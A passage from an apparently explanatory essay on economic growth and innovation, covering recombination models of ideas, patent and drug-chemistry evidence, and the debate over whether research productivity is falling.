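The formula counts some objects repeatedly because A and B can combine again at every step. Removing the repeats changes the sequence to 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17, so the growth is only slightly slower.

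When few combinations work, the explosion comes later but still happens. If one combination in 100 works, two objects take 85 steps to become more than 10 billion, and if one in 10,000 works, they take 7,800. For most of that time the number of objects barely grows. But each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next one takes at most half as long to appear. These intervals add up to a finite time, as the shrinking doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. The explosion also happens when larger combinations are much less likely to work. With success rates of 1 percent for pairs, 0.01 percent for triples and so on, it comes after 144 steps from two objects and 25 steps from ten.

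Extinction matters less than one might expect. With two objects and a success rate of 1 percent, combination adds 0.01 objects in the first step, while extinction at rate μ removes 2μ. The two balance when μ is 0.5 percent. Above that rate, all objects eventually disappear. Below it, the number of objects still explodes, though this takes 167 steps instead of 85 when μ is 0.4 percent, and 686 when μ is 0.4999 percent. With ten objects and the same success rate, no extinction rate below 100 percent can prevent the explosion. When chance plays a part, as in the version that Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) analyzed in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, a population near the balance point can either explode or die out.

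In their model, Cortês and colleagues also let single objects give rise to new ones, as when a designer improves a toy without borrowing from any other toy. If this process adds 1 percent per step and only one combination in a million succeeds, the number of objects grows exponentially for about 200 steps and then explodes with almost no warning. A long record of steady exponential growth therefore doesn't rule out an explosion later.

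Several authors have used recombination to explain why history sped up. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* starts from the economist Brian Arthur's view that inventions combine earlier ones, and notes that the number of inventions should then grow faster than exponentially. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) applies the adjacent possible to hyperbolic trends in several fields. Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere once people had enough things to combine.

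A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise resembles the history of income per person. But Kremer's population model gives a similar curve with φ at 0, so the shape alone is weak evidence for recombination. Growth in income per person has also been very steady over the last hundred years, when the formula would predict explosive growth.

The formula has no term for research effort. A fixed success rate implies that the same society can try 120 combinations at one step and 10^38 at the next. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits how many combinations people can create and test, but they leave it for later work.

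### More candidates than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the American economist Martin Weitzman compares research to a station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Each successful variety can become a parent of others, so the number of possible crosses grows rapidly. His growth model centers on people's limited ability to process potential ideas into usable form. He concludes that this ability ultimately limits growth more than the ability to generate new ideas does.

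*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this family of models, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and assumes that 1 percent of pairs produce a worthwhile new idea. Testing them all gives 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas now make 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 60 more. After five rounds there are 1.6 million untried pairs, and after six there are 153 million.

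Suppose each test costs $1 million. US economic output in 2020 was $21 trillion, enough to pay for 21 million tests a year. That is more than ten times what the fifth round needs, but not enough for the sixth. From then on, the number of untested pairs makes no difference, because researchers will never test them all.

This changes φ abruptly. Before the sixth round, a larger stock supplies more pairs to test, so discovery accelerates. Afterward, a fixed budget of 21 million tests yields 210,000 new ideas a year whether the stock is a million ideas or a billion, so φ is 0. Weitzman's economy can still grow exponentially, because new ideas raise income and people reinvest part of it in research. But that growth comes from rising research effort, and the combinations only ensure that researchers don't run out of things to try.

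The constant 1 percent success rate is an assumption. Ideas that are already complex combinations may be harder to combine further, in which case the success rate falls and growth can stop. If combining gets easier as the stock of ideas grows, perhaps because people invent better tools for finding good combinations, growth can become infinite. Weitzman's model allows both outcomes, and we can't tell which will happen just by counting combinations.

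The count of 2^N possible combinations also includes the worthless ones. When Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly agreed that the number was huge but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Some good combinations also go unmade because nobody connects two published findings, and no researcher has time to learn every field that might hold a useful idea.

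### The best of many recipes

In the example above, an idea is either useful or useless. In practice, usefulness is a matter of degree. A candle is useful, and a light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light. The economist Samuel Kortum modeled this in 1997. Each new idea has a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and producers use only the best idea found so far. Progress then depends on how quickly the best of K draws improves as K rises.

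If each new combination of ideas is like a random draw, the best idea found so far improves more and more slowly per draw. If the weather has no trend, the chance that today is the hottest of 100 days is 1 in 100, and the chance that it is the hottest of 10,000 is 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a new idea is less likely to set a record when more ideas have come before it. How much the record rises in the long run depends on the upper tail of the distribution of idea quality, meaning how quickly very good ideas become rare.

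Jones combines Kortum's draws with Weitzman's recipes. Take a thin tail, in which half of all recipes have a quality above 1, a quarter above 2, an eighth above 3 and so on. The share above any quality x is 1/2^x, so among K recipes about K/2^x are better than x. The best recipe lies roughly where this number falls to one:

K / 2^x = 1, so x = log₂ K

The best of a thousand recipes has a quality of about 10, the best of a million about 20, and the best of a billion about 30. Multiplying the number of recipes by a thousand adds only 10 to the quality of the best one.

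If the recipes are all the possible combinations of N ingredients, K is 2^N and the formula gives x = N, because the logarithm cancels the exponent. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion but only doubles the quality of the best recipe. If researchers add one ingredient a year, productivity rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Productivity grows at 2 percent a year only if the number of ingredients also grows at 2 percent a year.

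Jones has to explain the growth in ingredients separately. He applies his earlier equation, with φ below 1, to the number of ingredients researchers have evaluated, so steady growth again depends on a growing number of researchers.

Recombination doesn't increase the feedback, φ, here. Suppose a fixed group of researchers evaluates ten new ingredients every year, and earlier ingredients don't help them evaluate later ones. Each year the number of recipes multiplies by about a thousand, but productivity rises by only a constant amount, so φ measured by productivity is 0. If quality follows a bell curve, the best recipe improves only with the square root of the number of ingredients, and φ is −1.

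The result depends heavily on the tail. The table shows what happens when the number of ingredients grows at a steady g percent a year and researchers evaluate all 2^N recipes.

| Distribution of quality | The best of K recipes rises with | Growth of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | log(log K) | Linear, so percentage growth fades |
| Normal (bell curve) | square root of log K | Exponential, at g/2 percent |
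| Exponential | log K | Exponential, at g percent |
| Lognormal (slightly thick tail) | e to the power of the square root of log K | Faster than exponential |
| Pareto (thick tail) | a power of K | Explosive |

Kortum assumed that the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail. For example, each time quality doubles, the share of ideas above it might fall by three quarters. Four times as many draws would then double the best quality, so quality grows exponentially if the number of draws does. That happens if each researcher draws one idea a year and the number of researchers grows exponentially. If ideas really had a Pareto tail and researchers could also evaluate every combination, progress would explode.

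Jones tests the two models with patents. In Kortum's model, a record-breaking idea beats the old record by the same percentage on average, so steady growth needs only a constant number of such ideas each year. This fit Kortum's data, in which US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019, US inventors received 186,000 and foreign inventors another 204,000. Under Kortum's model, economic growth would have risen eightfold as a result, which did not happen. With a thin tail, each new record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth needs more and more of them.

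Changes in patent law account for some of the increase, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified by comparing the wording of each patent with earlier and later ones. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the century, though it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, and much of the later rise came from computing and electronics. This is reasonable evidence against a constant flow of valuable ideas, but weaker evidence for recombination, because the number of researchers also grew. If each researcher made small improvements at a steady rate, the curve would look similar.

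### Judging a recipe without testing it

Jones's model requires researchers to evaluate an enormous number of recipes. The 100th ingredient alone adds 2^99 of them, or about 6 × 10^29. Jones argues that people can reject bad recipes, such as chicken ice cream, at once and need time only for the good ones. He points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without working through billions of positions as a computer does. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so the work of evaluating good candidates doesn't grow for each person. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly thought that useless combinations never occurred to him.

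If each recipe did take real effort to reject, the number tested could grow no faster than research budgets, which can grow exponentially at best. With an exponential tail, productivity would then rise in a straight line and its percentage growth would fade toward zero.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl model a case in between, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes. In their model, researchers search well at first but get worse as the number of combinations grows, so progress slows without stopping. They expect AI to help in fields where there are too many combinations for people to search but not too many for machines. In the long run, they argue, any field accumulates too many ideas for any machine to search every combination. The US patent system's roughly 150,000 technology codes already allow a number of combinations about 45,000 digits long. Exhaustive search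 is hopeless at that scale, but the argument doesn't rule out a machine that, like the grandmaster, rarely considers bad candidates.

In an early draft, Jones (2020) considered letting every new idea be an ingredient for later ones, as Kauffman does. The number of recipes would then grow like a tower of powers, 2^2^2 and so on. He left this out because there are already too many recipes to evaluate, and adding more wouldn't help.

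Jones also assumes that the quality of each recipe is independent of the others. Two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients will probably perform alike, so a million similar recipes may give researchers far fewer than a million separate chances of a record. He expects his result to hold if the similarity in performance fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he does not work out the case in which it persists.

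### Two centuries of patents

US patents make it possible to count the combinations inventors have made. The Patent Office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues found that 77 percent of patents from 1790 to 2010 have at least two codes. In the 19th century nearly half had only one, but by the end of the period only about 12 percent did.

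About 60 percent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and this share stayed roughly constant for almost two hundred years. But the supply of new codes slowed sharply after about 1870. Inventors had used some 150,000 codes by the late 19th century, and the total is now about 161,000. These figures may exaggerate the slowdown, because the patent office relabels old patents whenever it creates a code, which can give a recently recognized technology an early date. Still, inventors have kept producing new combinations without a matching increase in new codes.

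The patent record fits Weitzman's account better than an adjacent possible equation with a constant success rate. The number of combinations in use has grown in step with the number of patents, while the number of possible combinations has grown far faster. The share in use has therefore fallen, whereas a constant success rate would have kept it fixed.

Inventors also don't combine things at random. Youn and colleagues estimate that if they did, two patents would use the same combination only about once in 10,000 times, yet 40 percent of patents reuse an existing one. Many of the others combine closely related technologies. About half of today's patents with several technology codes have all of them in one broad class, up from about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, widely considered a breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in a single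 class. This supports Jones's view that people can skip most bad combinations, though it could also mean that they miss good ones far from their own field.

A separate study of US patents by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, which Jones cites, found that the share based on new combinations rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. That is hard to reconcile with a constant 60 percent, so the trend is uncertain. Both studies strongly support the weak reading. Neither measures how much work went into each patent, so they can't show that a larger stock of technologies made inventors faster.

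### The parts of a drug

In drugs, new parts are easier to distinguish from new combinations. A typical small-molecule drug has a carbon backbone with several functional groups attached. These clusters of atoms largely determine what the drug does in the body. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) identified the functional groups in 13,786 anti-allergy drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010. One drug from 1986 joins two groups found in diphenhydramine, the active ingredient of Benadryl, with one found in fexofenadine, the active ingredient of Allegra.

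Only 13 percent of the drugs contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. Another 79 percent combined known groups in a way that was new to the firm, and the rest reused one of the firm's own combinations. The 79 percent falls to 65 percent when counting only combinations new to the whole market. Over the period, the share of drugs with a new group fell from 20 percent to 8 percent, and the share that used known groups in combinations new to the firm rose from 68 percent to 82 percent. The number of new drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year.

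Teng also found that a firm whose earlier drugs contained 1 percent more functional groups, the measure of its past knowledge, patented 1.07 percent more drugs over the next five years. Allowing for how many drugs the firm had already patented lowers the figure to 0.88 percent. These numbers would come close to the strong reading if they were treated as values of φ. But firms that know more groups probably also have more chemists and larger budgets, and Teng had no consistent data on sales or employment to account for this.

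The relationship does not hold for the market as a whole. The number of known groups rose throughout the period, and active firms increased from 116 in the early 1990s to 158 in the late 2000s, but the number of new drugs per year stayed about the same. Measured by drug output, φ for the field was at most about 0, unless total research effort fell. Greater knowledge may well help a firm outdo its rivals without speeding up the industry as a whole.

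Counting drugs may also hide a decline in their value. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new group raised the firm's share price more when it patented them, and later patents cited them more often. But recombination keeps progress going in the growth model that Teng fits to these data. Without it, growth is 80 percent lower in the short run and eventually falls to zero, because firms find it harder and harder to discover unused groups. This result depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data, but it makes it plausible that recombination can make up for a shortage of new parts, at least for a while.

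### AI and distant ideas

AI could change which combinations people attempt, since a system trained on many fields can suggest links that a specialist would miss. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies this in a purely theoretical model. Firms in the model choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant ideas are harder to combine but yield a larger advance and open up more opportunities for later research. AI performs some of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations.

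In the model, once AI makes research fast enough, firms become more cautious and combine ideas that are closer together. This is because automation also helps their competitors. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until someone else makes the next advance, and a bold success brings that moment closer by giving rivals more to build on.

In the main simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI does about 80 percent of the tasks. Beyond that point, distance falls, but knowledge keeps growing faster because advances come more often. With other settings, distance peaks at about 25 percent automation and growth peaks at about 70 percent, after which more automation slows growth. These percentages depend on chosen parameters, so they aren't forecasts. If distant combinations opened up no more opportunities than close ones, automation wouldn't cause distance to fall.

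Early evidence on whether AI broadens or narrows research is mixed. In one study cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, Qianyue Hao and colleagues looked at papers published from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. In another, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those whose structures scientists already had.

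The model assumes the strong reading, so it can't be used to argue that AI-assisted recombination will satisfy that reading. Each success multiplies the stock of knowledge by a factor that depends on the distance between the combined ideas, not on how much people already know, and a larger stock doesn't make the next success rarer. A fixed number of research firms therefore produces exponential growth, the φ = 1 case. If successes became rarer as the stock grew, or each one added a smaller percentage, growth would slow even with the same firms and the same AI.

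## Whether each discovery takes more effort than the last

Models of recombination can produce almost any value of φ, depending on how valuable the best combinations are and how many combinations people can test. Economists estimate the actual value by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research went into improving it.

The ratio of the two is research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of research effort. If 100 plant breeders raise yields by 2 percent a year, and it later takes 400 to achieve the same 2 percent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter. In the percentage form of the growth equation, with λ at 1, research productivity equals 1 / A^β. This gives a simple way to estimate the difficulty parameter:

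β = yearly percentage fall in research productivity / yearly percentage growth of A

The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Its second author is the Charles Jones who objected to Romer's model. Most later writers cite the 2020 journal version, which has the same main result. The study covers computer chips, four crops, several diseases, publicly traded firms and the US economy as a whole. It includes individual products partly to test Alwyn Young's explanation for flat growth rates, which is that extra researchers spread out over more products. If Young is right, research productivity should stay constant within each product.

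Few industries keep count of their researchers over decades, but many report what they spend. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's evidence review for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its research effort is 1,000 "effective researchers" in both years. Dividing by wages also adjusts for differences in talent, as long as less able researchers earn less.

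### Chips, crops, medicine and the economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treat this as steady growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. They add up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, including firms that are no longer prominent, such as Fairchild. By 2014, the industry was using 18 times as much research effort as in 1971 to achieve the same doubling. The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of the spending by conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung is counted as chip research.

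Research productivity in chips therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year while the number of transistors grew by 35 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.2.

Progress in growing corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat can be measured by yield per acre, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept growing at around 1.5 percent a year. The change in research productivity depends on which research is included. If only seed research is counted, research productivity in corn fell by a factor of 52. Adding research on pesticides and herbicides reduces the fall to a factor of 12, and in cotton it turns a fall into a rise.

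For medicine, the study first counts the new drugs approved each year in the United States. Approvals showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, while the industry's research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of papers or clinical trials on the disease. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006, the figure was just over one year.

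Papers and trials are an odd measure of effort, since researchers might publish more without doing more work. The choice between them also matters. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of 4.8 when measured by trials alone, but only 1.2 when measured by all cancer papers. It also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so φ may change as a field matures, as it does on an S-curve.

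Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain, is the measure of progress for the whole economy. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little less than half. Growth per unit of research effort therefore fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. If this continues, the United States will have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth from slowing.

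The table converts these results to φ, which is 1 − β. (For medicine, the study gives no β, because it measures progress in years of life or numbers of drugs instead of percentages.)

| Field | Rise in research effort | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.2 | −6.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 4.5 | −3.5 |
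| Cotton, seed research only | 10.6-fold | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1.7-fold | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Public firms' sales, over three decades | 3.8-fold | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 3.4 | −2.4 |

The figure for the economy is rough enough that economists usually round β to 3 and φ to −2, which is Jones's own estimate.

### Help in one case, hindrance in the other

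Taken literally, the φ values of 0.8 for chips and −2 for the whole economy imply that existing knowledge helps chip designers but hinders researchers overall. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles, the same researchers can add 74 percent more transistors a year than before. When the economy's productivity doubles, the same researchers can add only a quarter as much productivity a year as before.

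When φ is negative, old results still help engineers, who would not do better by forgetting them. But engineers have already made the easier improvements, and the added difficulty of the remaining ones outweighs that help. Chip designers presumably also made the easier improvements first, but each new generation of chips and tools helped them enough to make up for most of the added difficulty.

The gap between the two figures also depends on the units. A computer with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. If each doubling makes it only 5 percent more useful, progress measured by usefulness is a fifteenth as fast. The same research history then gives a β of 3 instead of 0.2, and φ for chips is −2, as in the economy. The very low figures for corn have a similar cause. Yields only doubled, and dividing the fall in research productivity by such slow growth gives a large β.

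The middle reading requires φ above 0, and whether chips meet that requirement depends on if we count transistors or what people get from them. The strong reading doesn't depend on units in this way, and every row in the table fails it except cotton with crop protection. Research effort for that row rose by only 70 percent in 40 years, so a few good harvests or a little uncounted research could reverse its result.

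These figures also assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate each other's work, part of the fall in research productivity comes from that duplication rather than from harder problems. φ is then about 0.9 for chips and −1 for the economy, still below 1 in both cases.

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because the industry went through more than 20 doublings of the transistor count in 43 years. Each doubling raised the effort needed for the next one by only about 14 percent. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies keep investing because so many other industries use chips that demand for better ones grew fast enough to make the extra research worth its rising cost.

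The results count against Young's explanation, since research productivity fell within individual products as well as in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research creating entirely new products could still be as productive as ever if all the added research went into improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely, because it would require the number of people inventing new kinds of product to stay constant while the population grew.

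### Percentages or amounts

Critics object that it is unreasonable to expect a constant number of researchers to produce a constant percentage growth rate. Clancy illustrates the dispute with US corn. Between 1980 and 2008, the country's agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. The growth rate therefore fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. By the percentage measure, ideas got harder to find, but the same research effort kept producing the same extra corn each year, which corresponds to φ = 0.

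*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the best-known critique of the study. It applies the same point to chips, where the effect is much larger. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. Each researcher became about 64,000 times as productive if one idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but only one-eighteenth as productive if it adds a fixed percentage. Both kinds of idea are easy to imagine. A design that uses 10 percent fewer components raises the count by a fixed percentage, while a thinner alloy on one side of each transistor might add a fixed number.

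Both results follow from the same value of φ, although they sound contradictory. Output per researcher rose 64,000-fold, while the yearly addition of transistors, and therefore the stock, rose about 1.16-million-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these numbers is 0.79, almost exactly the φ of 0.8 in the table. Existing knowledge helped each researcher add far more transistors, but output per researcher still grew more slowly than the stock. The critics' measure tests the middle reading, and the percentage measure tests the strong one.

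Guzey and colleagues have a stronger objection, which is that the study changes its measure. It measures progress in life expectancy in years instead of percentages because the rise has been roughly a straight line, but it uses percentages for crop yields, which have also risen in a straight line. If researchers always choose the measure by which past progress looks constant, output per year will be constant, and research productivity will fall whenever research effort rises. The choice affects the medical results. By the critics' calculations, the productivity of medical research fell by a factor of 1.9 if one idea raises life expectancy by a fixed percentage, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if each added year takes more ideas than the last.

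In a reply dated September 2021, Bloom and his co-authors agreed that ideas have no natural unit. They had measured progress in percentages because exponential growth has raised living standards for more than a century. Where rising effort produces only linear progress, they wrote, their case is stronger, since exponential growth would take even more effort. They had already conceded in their original paper that a better title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

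That is the relevant question for arguments about ever-faster progress. Constant effort can make knowledge grow exponentially only if φ is at least 1, and the critics' straight lines are evidence against that. But the study's title suggests a broader conclusion than its measure can support. Readers who take the title to mean that scientists now discover less than their predecessors are drawing a conclusion about the middle reading.

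### What productivity statistics miss

The figure for the whole economy matters most, because new technologies replace old ones. Guzey and colleagues point out that a 19th-century study of computing would have looked at mechanical gears, and nobody would have known that transistors were coming. Nicholas Bloom himself said in an interview that any single area is bound to slow down and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. His medical data partly address this, since they cover waves of new treatments from chemotherapy to gene therapy. The evidence for the whole economy comes from total factor productivity.

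Guzey and colleagues argue that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. In the US, it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy, it was 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 1970, but nobody believes that Italian technology went backward for half a century. The statistic covers everything that affects output apart from labor and capital, including recessions, regulation and how well managers use their workers.

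It also misses most of the value of free products. Wikipedia has over 60 times as many articles as the Encyclopaedia Britannica had but almost no revenue, so replacing Britannica with Wikipedia lowers measured output.

These are good objections to treating productivity as a direct measure of ideas, especially over a decade or in a single country. But they overturn the result only if the statistics missed enough growth. Suppose true productivity growth was 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s, and research effort then rose 23-fold. If φ and λ were both 1, growth would have risen to about 35 percent a year by the 2000s. Even with λ at 0.5, it would have reached 7 percent. Free encyclopedias and search engines can't plausibly account for a gap that large, and they mostly arrived at the end of the period.

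The middle reading is harder to rule out. If φ were 0, the same rise in effort would have brought growth to about 4 percent a year with λ at 1, and to about 2 percent with λ at 0.5. The statistics could be off by one percentage point a year. So the economy-wide figures are strong evidence against φ = 1 but only moderate evidence that φ is negative.

The critics also argue that US total factor productivity has risen linearly rather than exponentially since 1950. If they are right, the case against the strong reading is slightly stronger, because a rapidly growing research effort has not produced even a steady percentage growth rate.

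### What else changed besides knowledge

The calculation of β assumes that the growth of knowledge caused the whole fall in research productivity. But many other things changed between 1971 and 2014, and any that made researchers less productive will also raise the estimate.

For chips, Guzey and colleagues show how a few such changes could erase the result. They start with the 18-fold rise in effort and leave out research unrelated to semiconductors, which cuts it to 8-fold, the study's own low estimate. They then suppose that half of the remaining research was for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the most talented engineers moved to software, average ability could have fallen enough to cancel the remaining rise. Finally, if aging companies also made their researchers half as effective, ideas for better chips would have become easier to find.

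They present this as an exercise and consider it implausible that effort stayed constant. The last two steps are guesses, and the adjustment for wages should already capture some of the loss of talent. But because the number of transistors grew so much, even large disagreements about effort make little difference to φ. φ rises from 0.8 to 0.86 after the first step, 0.91 after the second, 1 after the third and 1.05 after the fourth. So in chips, φ is probably high but below 1, and the evidence is too weak to estimate it precisely.

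Researchers have proposed several other causes of falling research productivity. Clancy mentions private companies' retreat from basic science, the aging of the scientific workforce, and careers that depend on citations. Bloom and colleagues add that large firms may now do more research to defend their market position than to improve their products. Another possible cause is that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute, which would be an effect of accumulated knowledge. If the other causes matter more, better institutions could raise research productivity even if the problems stayed just as hard, and β would be lower than it looks.

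### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines how research spending leads to ideas and how ideas lead to economic growth, rather than comparing spending directly with growth. It uses patents to measure ideas and links US patents to Census Bureau records on private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021, matching 92 percent of the records for US-based patent owners. Earlier work, including the study of public firms by Bloom and colleagues, relied mostly on publicly listed companies, whose share of patents in these data fell from 63 to 55 percent.

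Fort and colleagues first check whether firms get fewer patents for their research spending. Among all firms in the government's research surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose by about half between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s. The ratio fell among listed companies, so a researcher who studied only those would have reached the opposite conclusion.

Because patents vary enormously in value, the study also counts breakthrough patents, identified using Kelly and colleagues' comparison of patent wording, and citations from other firms. Both rose relative to research spending. Breakthroughs surged in the 1990s with personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended the period above their starting level.

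A firm that increased its research budget by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more in the 2010s. This response to extra research spending, a firm-level version of λ, nearly doubled. The study also estimates how many patents the average firm gets in each five-year period after allowing for its research budget. If accumulated knowledge made discovery harder, this number should fall over time. The study calculated it in 18 ways, using different measures of patents and research, and it clearly fell in only 2 of them.

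These results conflict with a strongly negative φ but are compatible with φ below 1. If patents per dollar, which are a flow, stay constant while the stock grows, φ is 0. The strong reading requires them to rise as fast as the stock. The running total of US patents grew by a factor of 2.4, from about 4 million at the end of 1976 to about 9.5 million at the end of 2016, while patents per research dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5. With λ at 1, this gives a φ of roughly 0.5.

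That would make the middle reading true and the strong reading false, but the answer depends on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Research spending nearly tripled over the period. If λ is only 0.5, φ is slightly above 1, because researchers produced more patents despite the duplication. By this measure, the strong reading is at least possible.

The second step is from ideas to growth, and the link between patents and growth did not weaken. In the first five-year period, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. In the last period, from 2012 to 2017, it had 3.7 points more. These are correlations, and successful firms may patent more because they have more money for lawyers. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a collapse in the value of patents.

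Growth from everything else did decline. After allowing for a firm's own patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues find that average growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. Over the whole period, patents account for about 27 percent of the sales growth of patenting firms. The rest depends on factors that affect all firms at once, and Fort and colleagues can't tell which of them got worse.

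One possibility is that firms now learn less from each other, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their ideas. That would matter for the premise, since more knowledge can't help researchers who can't use it. Another possibility is that US firms increasingly design products at home and make them abroad, so US data miss some of the resulting sales. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

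If ideas are harder to find, adding researchers should raise growth. But Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* warns that adding researchers, human or artificial, might not help much if the obstacle comes after an idea is found.

### Can patents settle it?

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* looked at start-ups worth more than a billion dollars and found especially low patenting rates in e-commerce, financial services and consumer internet companies. It adds that economists have long known total patenting and productivity are barely correlated. If valuable ideas have moved into fields where few people patent, patent counts understate progress.

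Patent counts can also overstate the output of new ideas. Firms may patent inventions they would once have kept secret or ignored, and the patent office may become more lenient. The five-year averages include the effects of these changes, so a more lenient patent office could hide a real decline in ideas. The shift between industries also makes comparisons over time harder, because there is no obvious way to decide how many software patents equal one new machine. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, and software, telecommunications and data-processing firms now account for more than a third.

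So patents are useful evidence on the middle reading. They show that firms turn research money into new, usable and sometimes influential inventions at least as readily as they did in the 1970s. They are much weaker evidence on the strong reading, which is about proportional gains, because the total value of patented ideas could rise more slowly or more quickly than the number of patents.

The number of scientific papers per author is another measure of output per researcher. According to Clancy, it was very stable through the 20th century and has risen slightly since. This would put φ close to 0 for most of that period if all papers contributed equally, but they don't, and later papers may contribute less.

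### Counting innovations per person

Another approach is to count the innovations that historians consider important. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, took 7,198 events since the 15th century from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by world population. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research center, reasoned that if technology has no limit, people should become ever more productive at inventing as they have more technologies to build on. That expectation is the middle reading, with the whole population as the measure of effort.

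Huebner found that innovations per person peaked in the 19th century. A smooth curve through the data peaks in 1873. By the early 2000s, the world was producing about seven important developments a year per billion people. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) notes that the rate was the same in 1600. The 20th century had more innovations in total than the 19th, but population grew faster than the number of innovations. Huebner considered his estimate conservative, because education and income rose even more than population did.

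He then estimated that humanity had reached 85 percent of the economic limit of technology, meaning everything worth the cost of developing, and would reach 95 percent in 2038. He compared technology to a tree whose trunk and main branches people have already discovered, leaving mostly twigs and leaves. He also said the decline might instead come from people reaching the limits of the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence might reverse it.

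Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, said it would be better to track capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing, some of which have grown exponentially and some not. The futurist John Smart accepted the decline but thought that progress was becoming less visible because it was moving into the software that designs cars and runs supply chains. Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if nobody who chronicles technology notices it. That is a weak answer, since many small software improvements can add up to a large one without any single event for a historian to record.

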